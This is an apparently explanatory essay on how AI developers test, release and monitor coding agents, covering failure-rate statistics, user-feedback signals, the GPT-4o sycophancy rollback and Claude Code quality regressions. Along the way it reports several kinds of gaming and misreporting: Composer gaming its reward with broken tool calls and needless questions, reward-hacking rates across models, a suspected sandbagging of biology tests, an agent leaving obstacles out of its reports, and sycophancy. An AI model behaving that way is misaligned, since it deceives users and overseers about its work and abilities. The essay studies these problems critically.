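Severe failures by coding agents are so rare that a 10% rise in their rate is almost impossible to detect. If they happen once per 100,000 tasks, a company would need to run about 165 million tasks on each model for an 80% chance of noticing the rise. Even OpenAI's replay of 54,218 Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra would more likely than not have missed a rise of less than about a third. Finding no significant increase in a small test is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate hasn't risen, and a company that wanted to pass a poor model could do so by testing it less.

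An easy improvement is to compare each new model with a fixed reference, such as the best earlier model, instead of the latest one. The comparison then shows how small losses add up over several releases. The company has to keep the old model running and retest it whenever the test changes, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September.

### A fixed limit

An absolute bar sets a maximum rate of severe failures, regardless of how earlier models performed. The rate alone can mislead, because the harm also depends on how much people use the agent. At 10 million tasks a day, one severe failure per 100,000 tasks means 100 a day. If the rate doubled over eight releases while use grew tenfold, there would be about 2,000 severe failures a day.

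A model that fails less often can still cause more failures in total if people use it more. Suppose an old model causes five severe failures per 100,000 tasks and handles 10 million tasks a day, which gives 500 failures a day. A new model causes three per 100,000, but people find it more useful and give it 20 million tasks a day, so it causes 600. A relative bar, which compares the two failure rates, would approve the new model. That could still be the right decision, since the extra tasks have value and people might otherwise do them with a worse tool, but whoever makes it should know that total failures are expected to rise.

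There is no agreed number for an absolute limit, and a very low one is expensive to test, because showing that a model fails severely less than once per 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 tasks without a severe failure. A strict limit can also keep people on a worse product. In the example above, a limit of one per 100,000 would block the new model, which has three, and leave everyone using the current model, which has five, unless the company also withdrew that one.

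OpenAI has used both kinds of argument. It supported GPT-6 Astra largely by comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. It had earlier released GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped more often than GPT-5.5, because the absolute rate was low. In the same system card, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more forbidden sexual content in ChatGPT than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and accepted this because the rate "remains low". Each argument is sensible by itself, but a company that can cite the comparison when a model has improved and the low rate when it has got worse can approve almost any model.

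The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI does not always use that freedom. A company could remove the doubt by writing down the numbers before testing starts and requiring a model to pass both bars for severe failures. It could still allow exceptions, such as when the old model is worse and can't be withdrawn, if it explained them.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Standards for model behaviour are less formal. OpenAI has named the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short and has said that it holds the models it releases to a particularly high standard, but it has not published that standard.

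Outside testers give the company evidence that it doesn't fully control. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined the alignment of GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI published outside results that disagreed with its own. OpenAI's tests of biological abilities showed little change from GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. The UK institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the strongest models at hacking, but Irregular, another outside tester, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

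thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra noticed it was being evaluated on biology and held back, whether or not it did so deliberately. If he is right, a model could stay below a capability threshold by performing badly on the test, and the company would apply weaker safeguards than it should. The published results can't settle this, since testers who ask different questions will often get different answers from the same model. OpenAI says it is already preparing for a model that crosses the Critical level in biology, which is a sensible response when the tests conflict. None of these testers can stop a release. They can only make it more embarrassing.

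Governments have used three levels of pressure. The mildest was a request, like the one that led OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 preview to a small group. A request is quick and leaves the company responsible, but the company can refuse, and the public may never learn what the government tested or how it reached its view.

The strongest government intervention was the June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks. The company had already judged Fable 5 fit for the public, so the order overrode its release decision. Customers who had built the model into their work lost access and could do little about it. A government would cause less disruption by intervening before the launch, but it would then need its own people to test every major model in time, or have to rely on the company's results.

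James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI in June and later asked for a temporary injunction to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Asianet Newsable that governments have a necessary role in setting broad standards. The injunction would go much further, because it would let an outsider hold up the release of a particular model.

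### Should companies have this much discretion?

Defenders of company discretion argue that the developer knows the model best, because its staff have used it for weeks, read its reasoning and seen failures that no test was designed to catch. A fixed rule can also be too strict or too lax. OpenAI published its current framework in April 2025, before coding agents had many users, and a rule written then about how agents should report obstacles would probably have been useless. The strongest evidence for this view is that companies have given up sales by withholding models. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before a conference for the developers who would have bought it, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most customers.

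Critics reply that OpenAI judges its own product while racing a competitor. thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting its regressions plainly, but he doubts that its safeguards would be enough when it mattered most, and he doesn't think it has a plan to stop models from evading monitors. Publishing a fault also doesn't fix it. A customer who reads that GPT-6.2 tends not to mention obstacles can ask the agent to list every test it did not run, but most customers won't read the system card.

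The disagreement is partly about whether outsiders can tell a strict decision from a lenient one. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it has some limit, but without the scores, nobody outside the company can tell by how much the model missed it. If the model missed narrowly, the limit may be strict. If it was far worse than any earlier model, the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a borderline case.

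Independent tests can help by comparing different companies' models. Gray Swan, a startup that pays for its own public assessments, measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model tested. The rate was 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These tests came after the releases, cover only one kind of misconduct, and probably elicit more of it than ordinary work does. They don't measure how often GPT-6.2 leaves obstacles out of its reports.

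OpenAI's defenders can fairly cite the 0.8% figure as a sign that its private standard produces better-behaved models. But the same results weaken the general case for letting companies set their own standards, because all of these companies decided that their models were ready. A customer choosing between coding agents can't assume that "we tested it and it met our bar" means the same thing from each company. With a shared minimum standard for severe failures, companies could still use their own judgment to withhold a model that passed, as OpenAI might have done with GPT-6.1 Astra whatever the rule.

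## What user feedback shows

Once outsiders start using a coding agent, its developer can learn from their opinions, such as a thumbs-down rating, and from their behavior. Users usually provide behavioral evidence without meaning to, for example by accepting a suggestion and deleting it an hour later, or by never opening the program again. Companies use both kinds of feedback to decide whether to release an update to more people, and some also use it to train the next model.

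### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Whether a reply pleased the user at the time | People may like a flattering or confident reply that is wrong |
| Bug reports | Faults that users noticed and took the trouble to describe | Silent failures produce no reports |
| Accepted suggestions | Whether code looked good enough to try | Users may rewrite it, or find a fault later |
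| Code kept after a week | Whether code survived early use | Bad code survives if nobody notices the fault, and all code survives in an abandoned project |
| Return visits | Whether people want to go on using the tool | They may value comfort over results, or their employer may have chosen the tool |
| A/B tests | Whether a change to the product caused a change in one of the other signals | The result is only as good as the signal |

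Programmers often have to edit the AI suggestions they accept. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied experienced programmers who mostly used the code editor Cursor. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

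A merged pull request is stronger evidence because a second person has usually looked at the code. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver* (2025) cites research in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. But METR's reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Part of the gap may be because programmers choose which of the agent's attempts to submit and can repair them first, while METR's reviewers saw the agents' unaided work. The merge rate therefore reflects the work of both the programmer and the agent.

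Merging an agent's code also takes work from reviewers, which a company may miss if it asks only the people who prompt the agent. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so the gains did not fully translate into more finished software.

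Cursor tries to measure quality over a longer period. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that remains in the user's project after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to another feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes in an error message. Both measures would count an incomplete fix for the login bug as a success until somebody tried to log in with no password value at all, because the user would keep the code and move on.

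Even so, these signals can show which of two versions is better if errors in the signals affect both equally. In one A/B test, Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations. It made a negligible difference to quality, so the company dropped the idea.

### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on these choices using reinforcement learning, which gives each of a model's actions a numerical reward and makes highly rewarded actions more likely.

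Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jain's simplified scheme gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, then

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will learn to show nothing when the chance is lower. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere.

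The training method needs users' reactions to the current version, because reactions to an older version concern suggestions that the new one might not make. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and trains the next one. This cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, when Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Releasing this often is tolerable partly because users see every suggestion before they accept it.

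Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures describe the same amount of programming, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49. Fewer distractions are an improvement, but the figures don't show that the accepted code was any better.

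### Extending the method to agents

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, the model behind its own coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant regression.

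In Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor gives no margins of error, but a company of its size can detect changes this small. For example, if users had previously kept 80% of edits, and each edit were independent, about 7,300 edits per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase in kept edits.

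Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor started counting those calls as failures. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward for edits after its monitoring showed Composer making fewer of them.

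Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulated exercise, because real users want their work done. That is plausible for unnecessary questions, which users notice, but much less so for a hidden security flaw, since a user who doesn't see it will react as if the code were good.

Artificial tasks have their own loopholes. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model that Cursor trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. The agent found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the deleted function's signature (its name and inputs).

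### Rewarding code that is easy to accept

Training an agent on whether users accept its changes can make it worse, even if every user reacts sensibly. Suppose an agent can fix the login bug in two ways. The first changes three lines and reports success, but leaves the missing-value gap open. The second closes both gaps, changes several files and warns the user that the security log isn't recording blocked attempts. Users in a hurry accept the first fix 80% of the time and the second 60%.

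Under Jain's simplified reward, the first fix earns an average of 0.55 and the second 0.35. Training would therefore make the agent more likely to produce the incomplete fix, because it is shorter and comes with good news. Training on this reward could also teach an agent to agree with a programmer who has misdiagnosed a bug, since people probably accept code more readily when it confirms their theory.

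A company can reduce the problem by waiting for better evidence, such as whether a reviewer later had to repair the code. But waiting makes a five-hour training cycle impossible, and the model may have changed by the time the feedback arrives. Jackson and colleagues expect agents that work alone for hours to get less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A company can also keep a set of tests with known answers out of training. If acceptance rises while the score on those tests falls, users are probably accepting worse code.

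### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of user approval misleading a company about a release is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users instead of being honest or helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

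OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update had looked good in most of OpenAI's checks before launch. It generally scored well on offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests that could influence the launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

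Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched it despite these concerns because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and A/B results more weight than the testers' judgement.

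OpenAI could have tested for the behavior that made testers uneasy, for example by asking the model the same question on behalf of two users with opposite opinions and checking whether it agreed with both. A larger A/B test would only have shown with more certainty that people liked the new model, not that they liked it partly for bad reasons. The previous version worked well enough that a few days' delay would have done little harm.

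Two days after the rollout finished, it was clear to OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It also promised several changes to its process:

- Reliability, deception, hallucination (inventing facts) and personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
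- Testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Some launches would get an extra "alpha" phase for volunteers.
- Announcements of even small updates would list known limitations.

OpenAI's later decisions are partly consistent with these promises. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems with the model's behaviour, and it published GPT-6.2's regressions at launch. But one of those regressions was in honesty, so behavioural problems do not always block a launch. OpenAI based its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra on internal tests, so that decision doesn't show whether it would now stop a launch because testers felt uneasy about a model that scored well.

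### Programmers who thought they were faster

Users can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

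The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The estimated slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. The programmers were also working on large projects that they knew very well, where AI had less to offer than it would to a newcomer. After the trial, 69% of them continued to use Cursor. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be a good reason to keep a tool that slowed them down. But a company would have been wrong to treat their continued use or their own estimates as evidence that the tool saved time.

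The tools in that trial are now more than a year old, and the result provides little evidence about current agents. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this trial no longer gave a reliable signal, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. METR had also cut programmers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

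Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a programmer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 20% of the total time. If the programmer withholds 20 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 12.5%.

METR (2026) estimated that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR considers these estimates a likely lower bound on the true saving, which assumes that programmers are roughly right about which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial showed that they can be wrong about its overall effect. Some programmers also worked on other things while waiting for the agent, which made their recorded times unreliable. The follow-up is a good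 reason to stop citing the 19% slowdown as current, but it doesn't establish how large the speed-up is now.

Surveys of programmers don't settle how much AI tools help them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's staff, who know about its earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

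*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot, uses a newer design in which every participant works with AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them all the same task, making a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A single task can't represent programming in general, and the design doesn't show how either model compares with working by hand. It does provide the comparison a company needs when deciding whether to replace one model with another.

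### Judging 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic couldn't ask users whether they got what they wanted, so it had a language model read each session and judge whether the person succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. It excluded sessions without a clear goal, which made up 7.7% of the total.

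Anthropic also defined a stricter measure, verified success. The model must judge that the session succeeded, and the transcript must contain at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that match the request or the user's explicit confirmation. The choice of measure makes a large difference:

| User's apparent expertise in the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
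|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Claude rated the users' expertise from the same transcripts. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and with users from similar occupations, so the gap in verified success between experts and other users is not simply due to experts choosing easier jobs. But the ratings partly depended on what users asked Claude to verify. Someone who asks for tests looks more expert and also creates the evidence that counts as verified success, which could exaggerate the gap.

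The results still matter for release decisions because they suggest that a developer's own staff, most of whom know their subject well, will have more success with an agent than novices will. Job title mattered less than knowledge of the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

Neither measure shows whether the code was correct or whether anyone used it later. A session that fixed half the login bug, passed its tests and ended with "thanks" would count as a verified success. Managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupation, and Anthropic suggests this may be partly because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

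### Consent and missing users

Coding sessions can contain an employer's private code, passwords and customers' records. A programmer who agrees to share a session may have no right to share these, and the customers won't have agreed. Anthropic describes its study as privacy-preserving, and it published statistics and paraphrased examples, many of them from a public dataset. Training on sessions raises a harder problem, because language models sometimes reproduce their training data, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench showed. A user may be content to appear in a statistic but object to their code being used to train a model that competitors also use.

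Respecting these objections leaves gaps in the evidence. OpenAI's deployment simulations of ChatGPT, for example, left out Enterprise customers and users who had not agreed to share their conversations. If coding data follows the same pattern, developers will know least about the customers most protective of their code, such as banks and hospitals.

People who give up on an agent also disappear from the data. In Anthropic's study, when sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for other users. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If half of the dissatisfied ones leave, the share of satisfied users rises from 70% to 82% even though the agent hasn't improved. A company can check for this by tracking everyone who started in a given month and asking some of those who left why they did.

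Anthropic's study also excluded non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and no person directs it, though the company says this is a substantial share of activity. Nobody is there to press a thumbs-down button or complain, so developers get the least feedback on the agent's least supervised work. They have to rely more on automated checks and on the reviewers who later read the code.

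## Catching a decline in quality after release

Companies keep changing their coding agents after launch. For example, Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists new versions on both 17 and 18 April 2026. Any change to the model, the harness's instructions or a default setting can affect how well the agent works, so the company has to show again that the product is good enough. Most changes do no harm, and nobody can repeat a full release review every day, so the company needs a way to notice the few harmful changes, including those its regression tests miss.

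### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes, none of which affected customers who used its models through the API.

| Change | In effect | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
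| A bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | It forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools |
| An instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | It wrote slightly worse code |

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes effort as a setting that controls how much work the model does on a request, including how many files it reads and how many steps it takes before returning to the user. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster and made users' allowances last longer. The company made medium the default and announced the change in a dialog box. When people complained, it made the setting easier to find,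 but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored high effort as the default and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

The bug came from an attempt to save money for users who returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can later see why it made each change. It also keeps a processed copy of the conversation in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, but the copy expires when the session sits idle. Anthropic wanted to delete the older reasoning just once, after the session had been idle for an hour, since the servers had to process the conversation again anyway. The new code also deleted it on every later turn, leaving only the latest block of reasoning.

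Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and asks the agent to finish fixing the login bug. The agent finds that some old accounts have no password value and adds a check for them. A few turns later, the programmer asks it to tidy up. The agent can see the check but not the reason for it, so it may delete the check. The bug that made the agent lose its earlier reasoning also forced the servers to reprocess conversations more often, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early.

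Anthropic added the instruction to be brief because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. The instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply unless the task needed more. It shipped on the same day as Opus 4.7 and also applied to older models.

### Why the checks missed them

Anthropic knew from its tests that lower effort gave slightly worse results, but it misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that internal tests and staff use failed to catch any of the three problems, which is too strong a claim for this one.

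The reasoning bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and staff use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

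Some users regularly work in idle sessions, which Anthropic described as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a short post about the postmortem, Willison (2026) counted 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new sessions. A tester who opens a fresh session for each check would miss problems that appear only in idle ones.

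The brevity instruction passed several weeks of internal testing because the tests were too narrow. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the instructions, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Many staff were also using a build for testing new features, so their experience did not reliably reflect the public version.

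### From complaints to causes

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Because the changes reached different users at different times, they looked like one vague decline in quality. The company says it could find the faults because people sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

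It also tried its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. This suggests that better reviewers could catch such bugs earlier. However, one bug is very little evidence, and the testers already knew there was a bug to find.

Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and promised several changes:

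- More staff would use the exact public build.
- Every change to the harness's instructions would go through a broad set of tests on each model, and engineers would keep measuring the effect of individual lines.
- Instructions written for one model would apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the agent less capable would go out gradually, after a period of use on a small scale.

The company did not say how large a decline these checks should be able to detect, or how long the waiting period should be.

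Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had already cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not just an explanation weeks later. That criticism is fair, because a team that had known in March that the default effort setting had changed, or that Anthropic was investigating, could have raised the setting or reviewed the agent's work more carefully. Anthropic did announce the lower default, but one user in a Hacker News discussion missed the announcement and lost about a day repairing the results.

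### One team's session logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). In early April she filed a complaint on GitHub with an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. *Thinking Depth Regression* (Agent Hypervisor, 2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who posted the text, which Claude wrote from the logs, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

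The analysis compares how the agent worked at different times:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits without reading is more likely to break surrounding code, so these are plausible signs of worse work. InfoQ thinks the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the dates match much less well. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 a week later, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The logs end on 1 April, six days after the reasoning bug began and two weeks before the brevity instruction. So Anthropic's account can explain only part of the decline the team measured.

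Boris Cherny, replying on Hacker News as bcherny, pointed to another change. When Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, the model began setting the length of its own thinking. The timing fits, although Cherny said this generally works better than a fixed budget. He also said that hiding the model's reasoning from users, which the analysis had blamed, affected only the display. The report's author replied that the agent still thought too little with effort at its maximum and the new thinking mode switched off. If so, neither setting fully explains the problem.

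The team's work had changed too. It ran one to three sessions at a time in February and more than five or ten in early March, across ten projects, and different projects may need different amounts of reading. A script that caught the agent trying to stop early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. That difference may mean nothing, because benvanik describes the script as unnecessary in the earlier period, which suggests that nobody had written it yet.

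The logs are good evidence that the agent behaved differently for this team, but weak evidence about why. The same measures would still give a developer an early warning that is easy to collect, since it can count interruptions and edits to unread files over far more sessions without knowing the right answer to any task. A sudden change would only be a reason to investigate, because a better model might need to read less.

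### Server faults in 2025

Seven months earlier, faults in the servers that run Anthropic's models had caused a different kind of decline, which affected API customers as well as Claude Code (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations.
- **Wrong characters.** From 25 August, a faulty configuration sometimes made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code.
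- **Missing words.** On 26 August, engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a fault in a fast method for finding the likeliest next piece of text, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The routing fault shows that a decline can grow long after the release that caused it. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and engineers who watched closely for only the first week would have seen nothing worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests among servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

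Anthropic already tried changes on small groups before releasing them widely, but this did not help enough because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. The company rolled back the faulty changes, fixed the routing and promised to test quality continuously on the live servers.

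Such tests would probably have missed the April faults. A test that sends requests to the API would have passed throughout, because the API was working. To catch a fault in the harness, a company has to test the program that customers run, with its default settings, and sometimes leave it idle for an hour.

### The arithmetic of a small decline

Server errors are easy to notice. In Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a status report from 27 November, the company announced a fix six minutes after first reporting the problem. When quality declines, replies still look normal but are a little more likely to be wrong, so the company has to check many of them to see the difference.

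Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 67%. A company wants an 80% chance of detecting this, called 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version attempts separate, independent tasks, the number of tasks that each one needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)^2

where p1 and p2 are the old and new success rates. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. With 0.70 and 0.67, n is about 3,760.

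| Success rate falls from 70% to | Tasks needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 60% | 350 |
| 65% | 1,370 |
| 67% | 3,760 |
| 69% | 33,300 |

A test with 500 tasks per version would detect the three-point fall only about 17% of the time. Anthropic has not said how many tasks it used to get its 3% figure, or whether that figure means three percentage points. If it means 3% of a 70% success rate, or 2.1 points, the company would need about 7,600 tasks per version.

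Testing both versions on the same tasks requires fewer tasks than testing each on a separate set, because only the tasks where their results differ affect the comparison. If only the old version solves 8% of the tasks and only the new one solves another 5%, about 1,130 tasks are enough to detect the decline. The reduction depends on the versions agreeing on most tasks, which is likely after a small change to the instructions.

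Live use provides plenty of sessions. If an agent runs a million sessions a day, 1% of its users would produce 3,760 in about nine hours. But the company would have to judge those sessions by indirect signs such as interruptions.

Averages also hide faults that affect only some sessions. Suppose one session in ten resumes after a long break, and a bug cuts success in those sessions from 70% to 55%. The overall rate falls by only 1.5 points, which takes about 14,900 sessions per version to detect. Detecting the drop in resumed sessions alone would take 160 of them, or about 1,600 sessions of all kinds, per version, but the company would first have to think of checking that group separately.

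Frequent releases lead to more false alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate, a company that tests 20 versions with no decline in quality has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Engineers who investigate too many false alarms may start to ignore warnings.

### Gradual rollout, soak periods and rollback

In a gradual rollout, a company gives a change to a small share of users, compares them with everyone else and expands step by step. Waiting at small scale before expanding, called a soak period, gives slow faults time to appear. Removing one change at a time (ablation) shows which part of a release caused a decline. A rollback restores the previous version. Companies often put a change behind a feature flag, a switch that lets them turn it off without shipping a new version.

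| Fault | Gradual rollout | Soak period | Removing one change at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower effort | Probably, if Anthropic had compared complaints in the two groups | Probably, since complaints began soon afterwards | Unnecessary, as tests had already shown the loss |
| Discarded reasoning | Possibly, through usage limits running out faster | Probably, if outside users had time to leave and resume sessions | Only to confirm the cause |
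| Brevity instruction | Unlikely without thousands of sessions | Unlikely by itself | Yes, this is how Anthropic found it |

The brevity instruction would have been hard to catch in a rollout, even with enough sessions, because it arrived with a new model, Opus 4.7. If the model had raised the success rate by five points and the instruction had lowered it by three, the rate would still have risen by two. To measure the instruction's effect, Anthropic would have needed to give some users the new model without it.

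Ablation, which removes one line of a prompt at a time, can miss harm that involves several lines. Anthropic says the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. If two lines both tell an agent to be brief, removing either one may change nothing, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that both are harmless. Ablation also takes many runs, about 150,000 to test each line of a 40-line prompt on 3,760 tasks.

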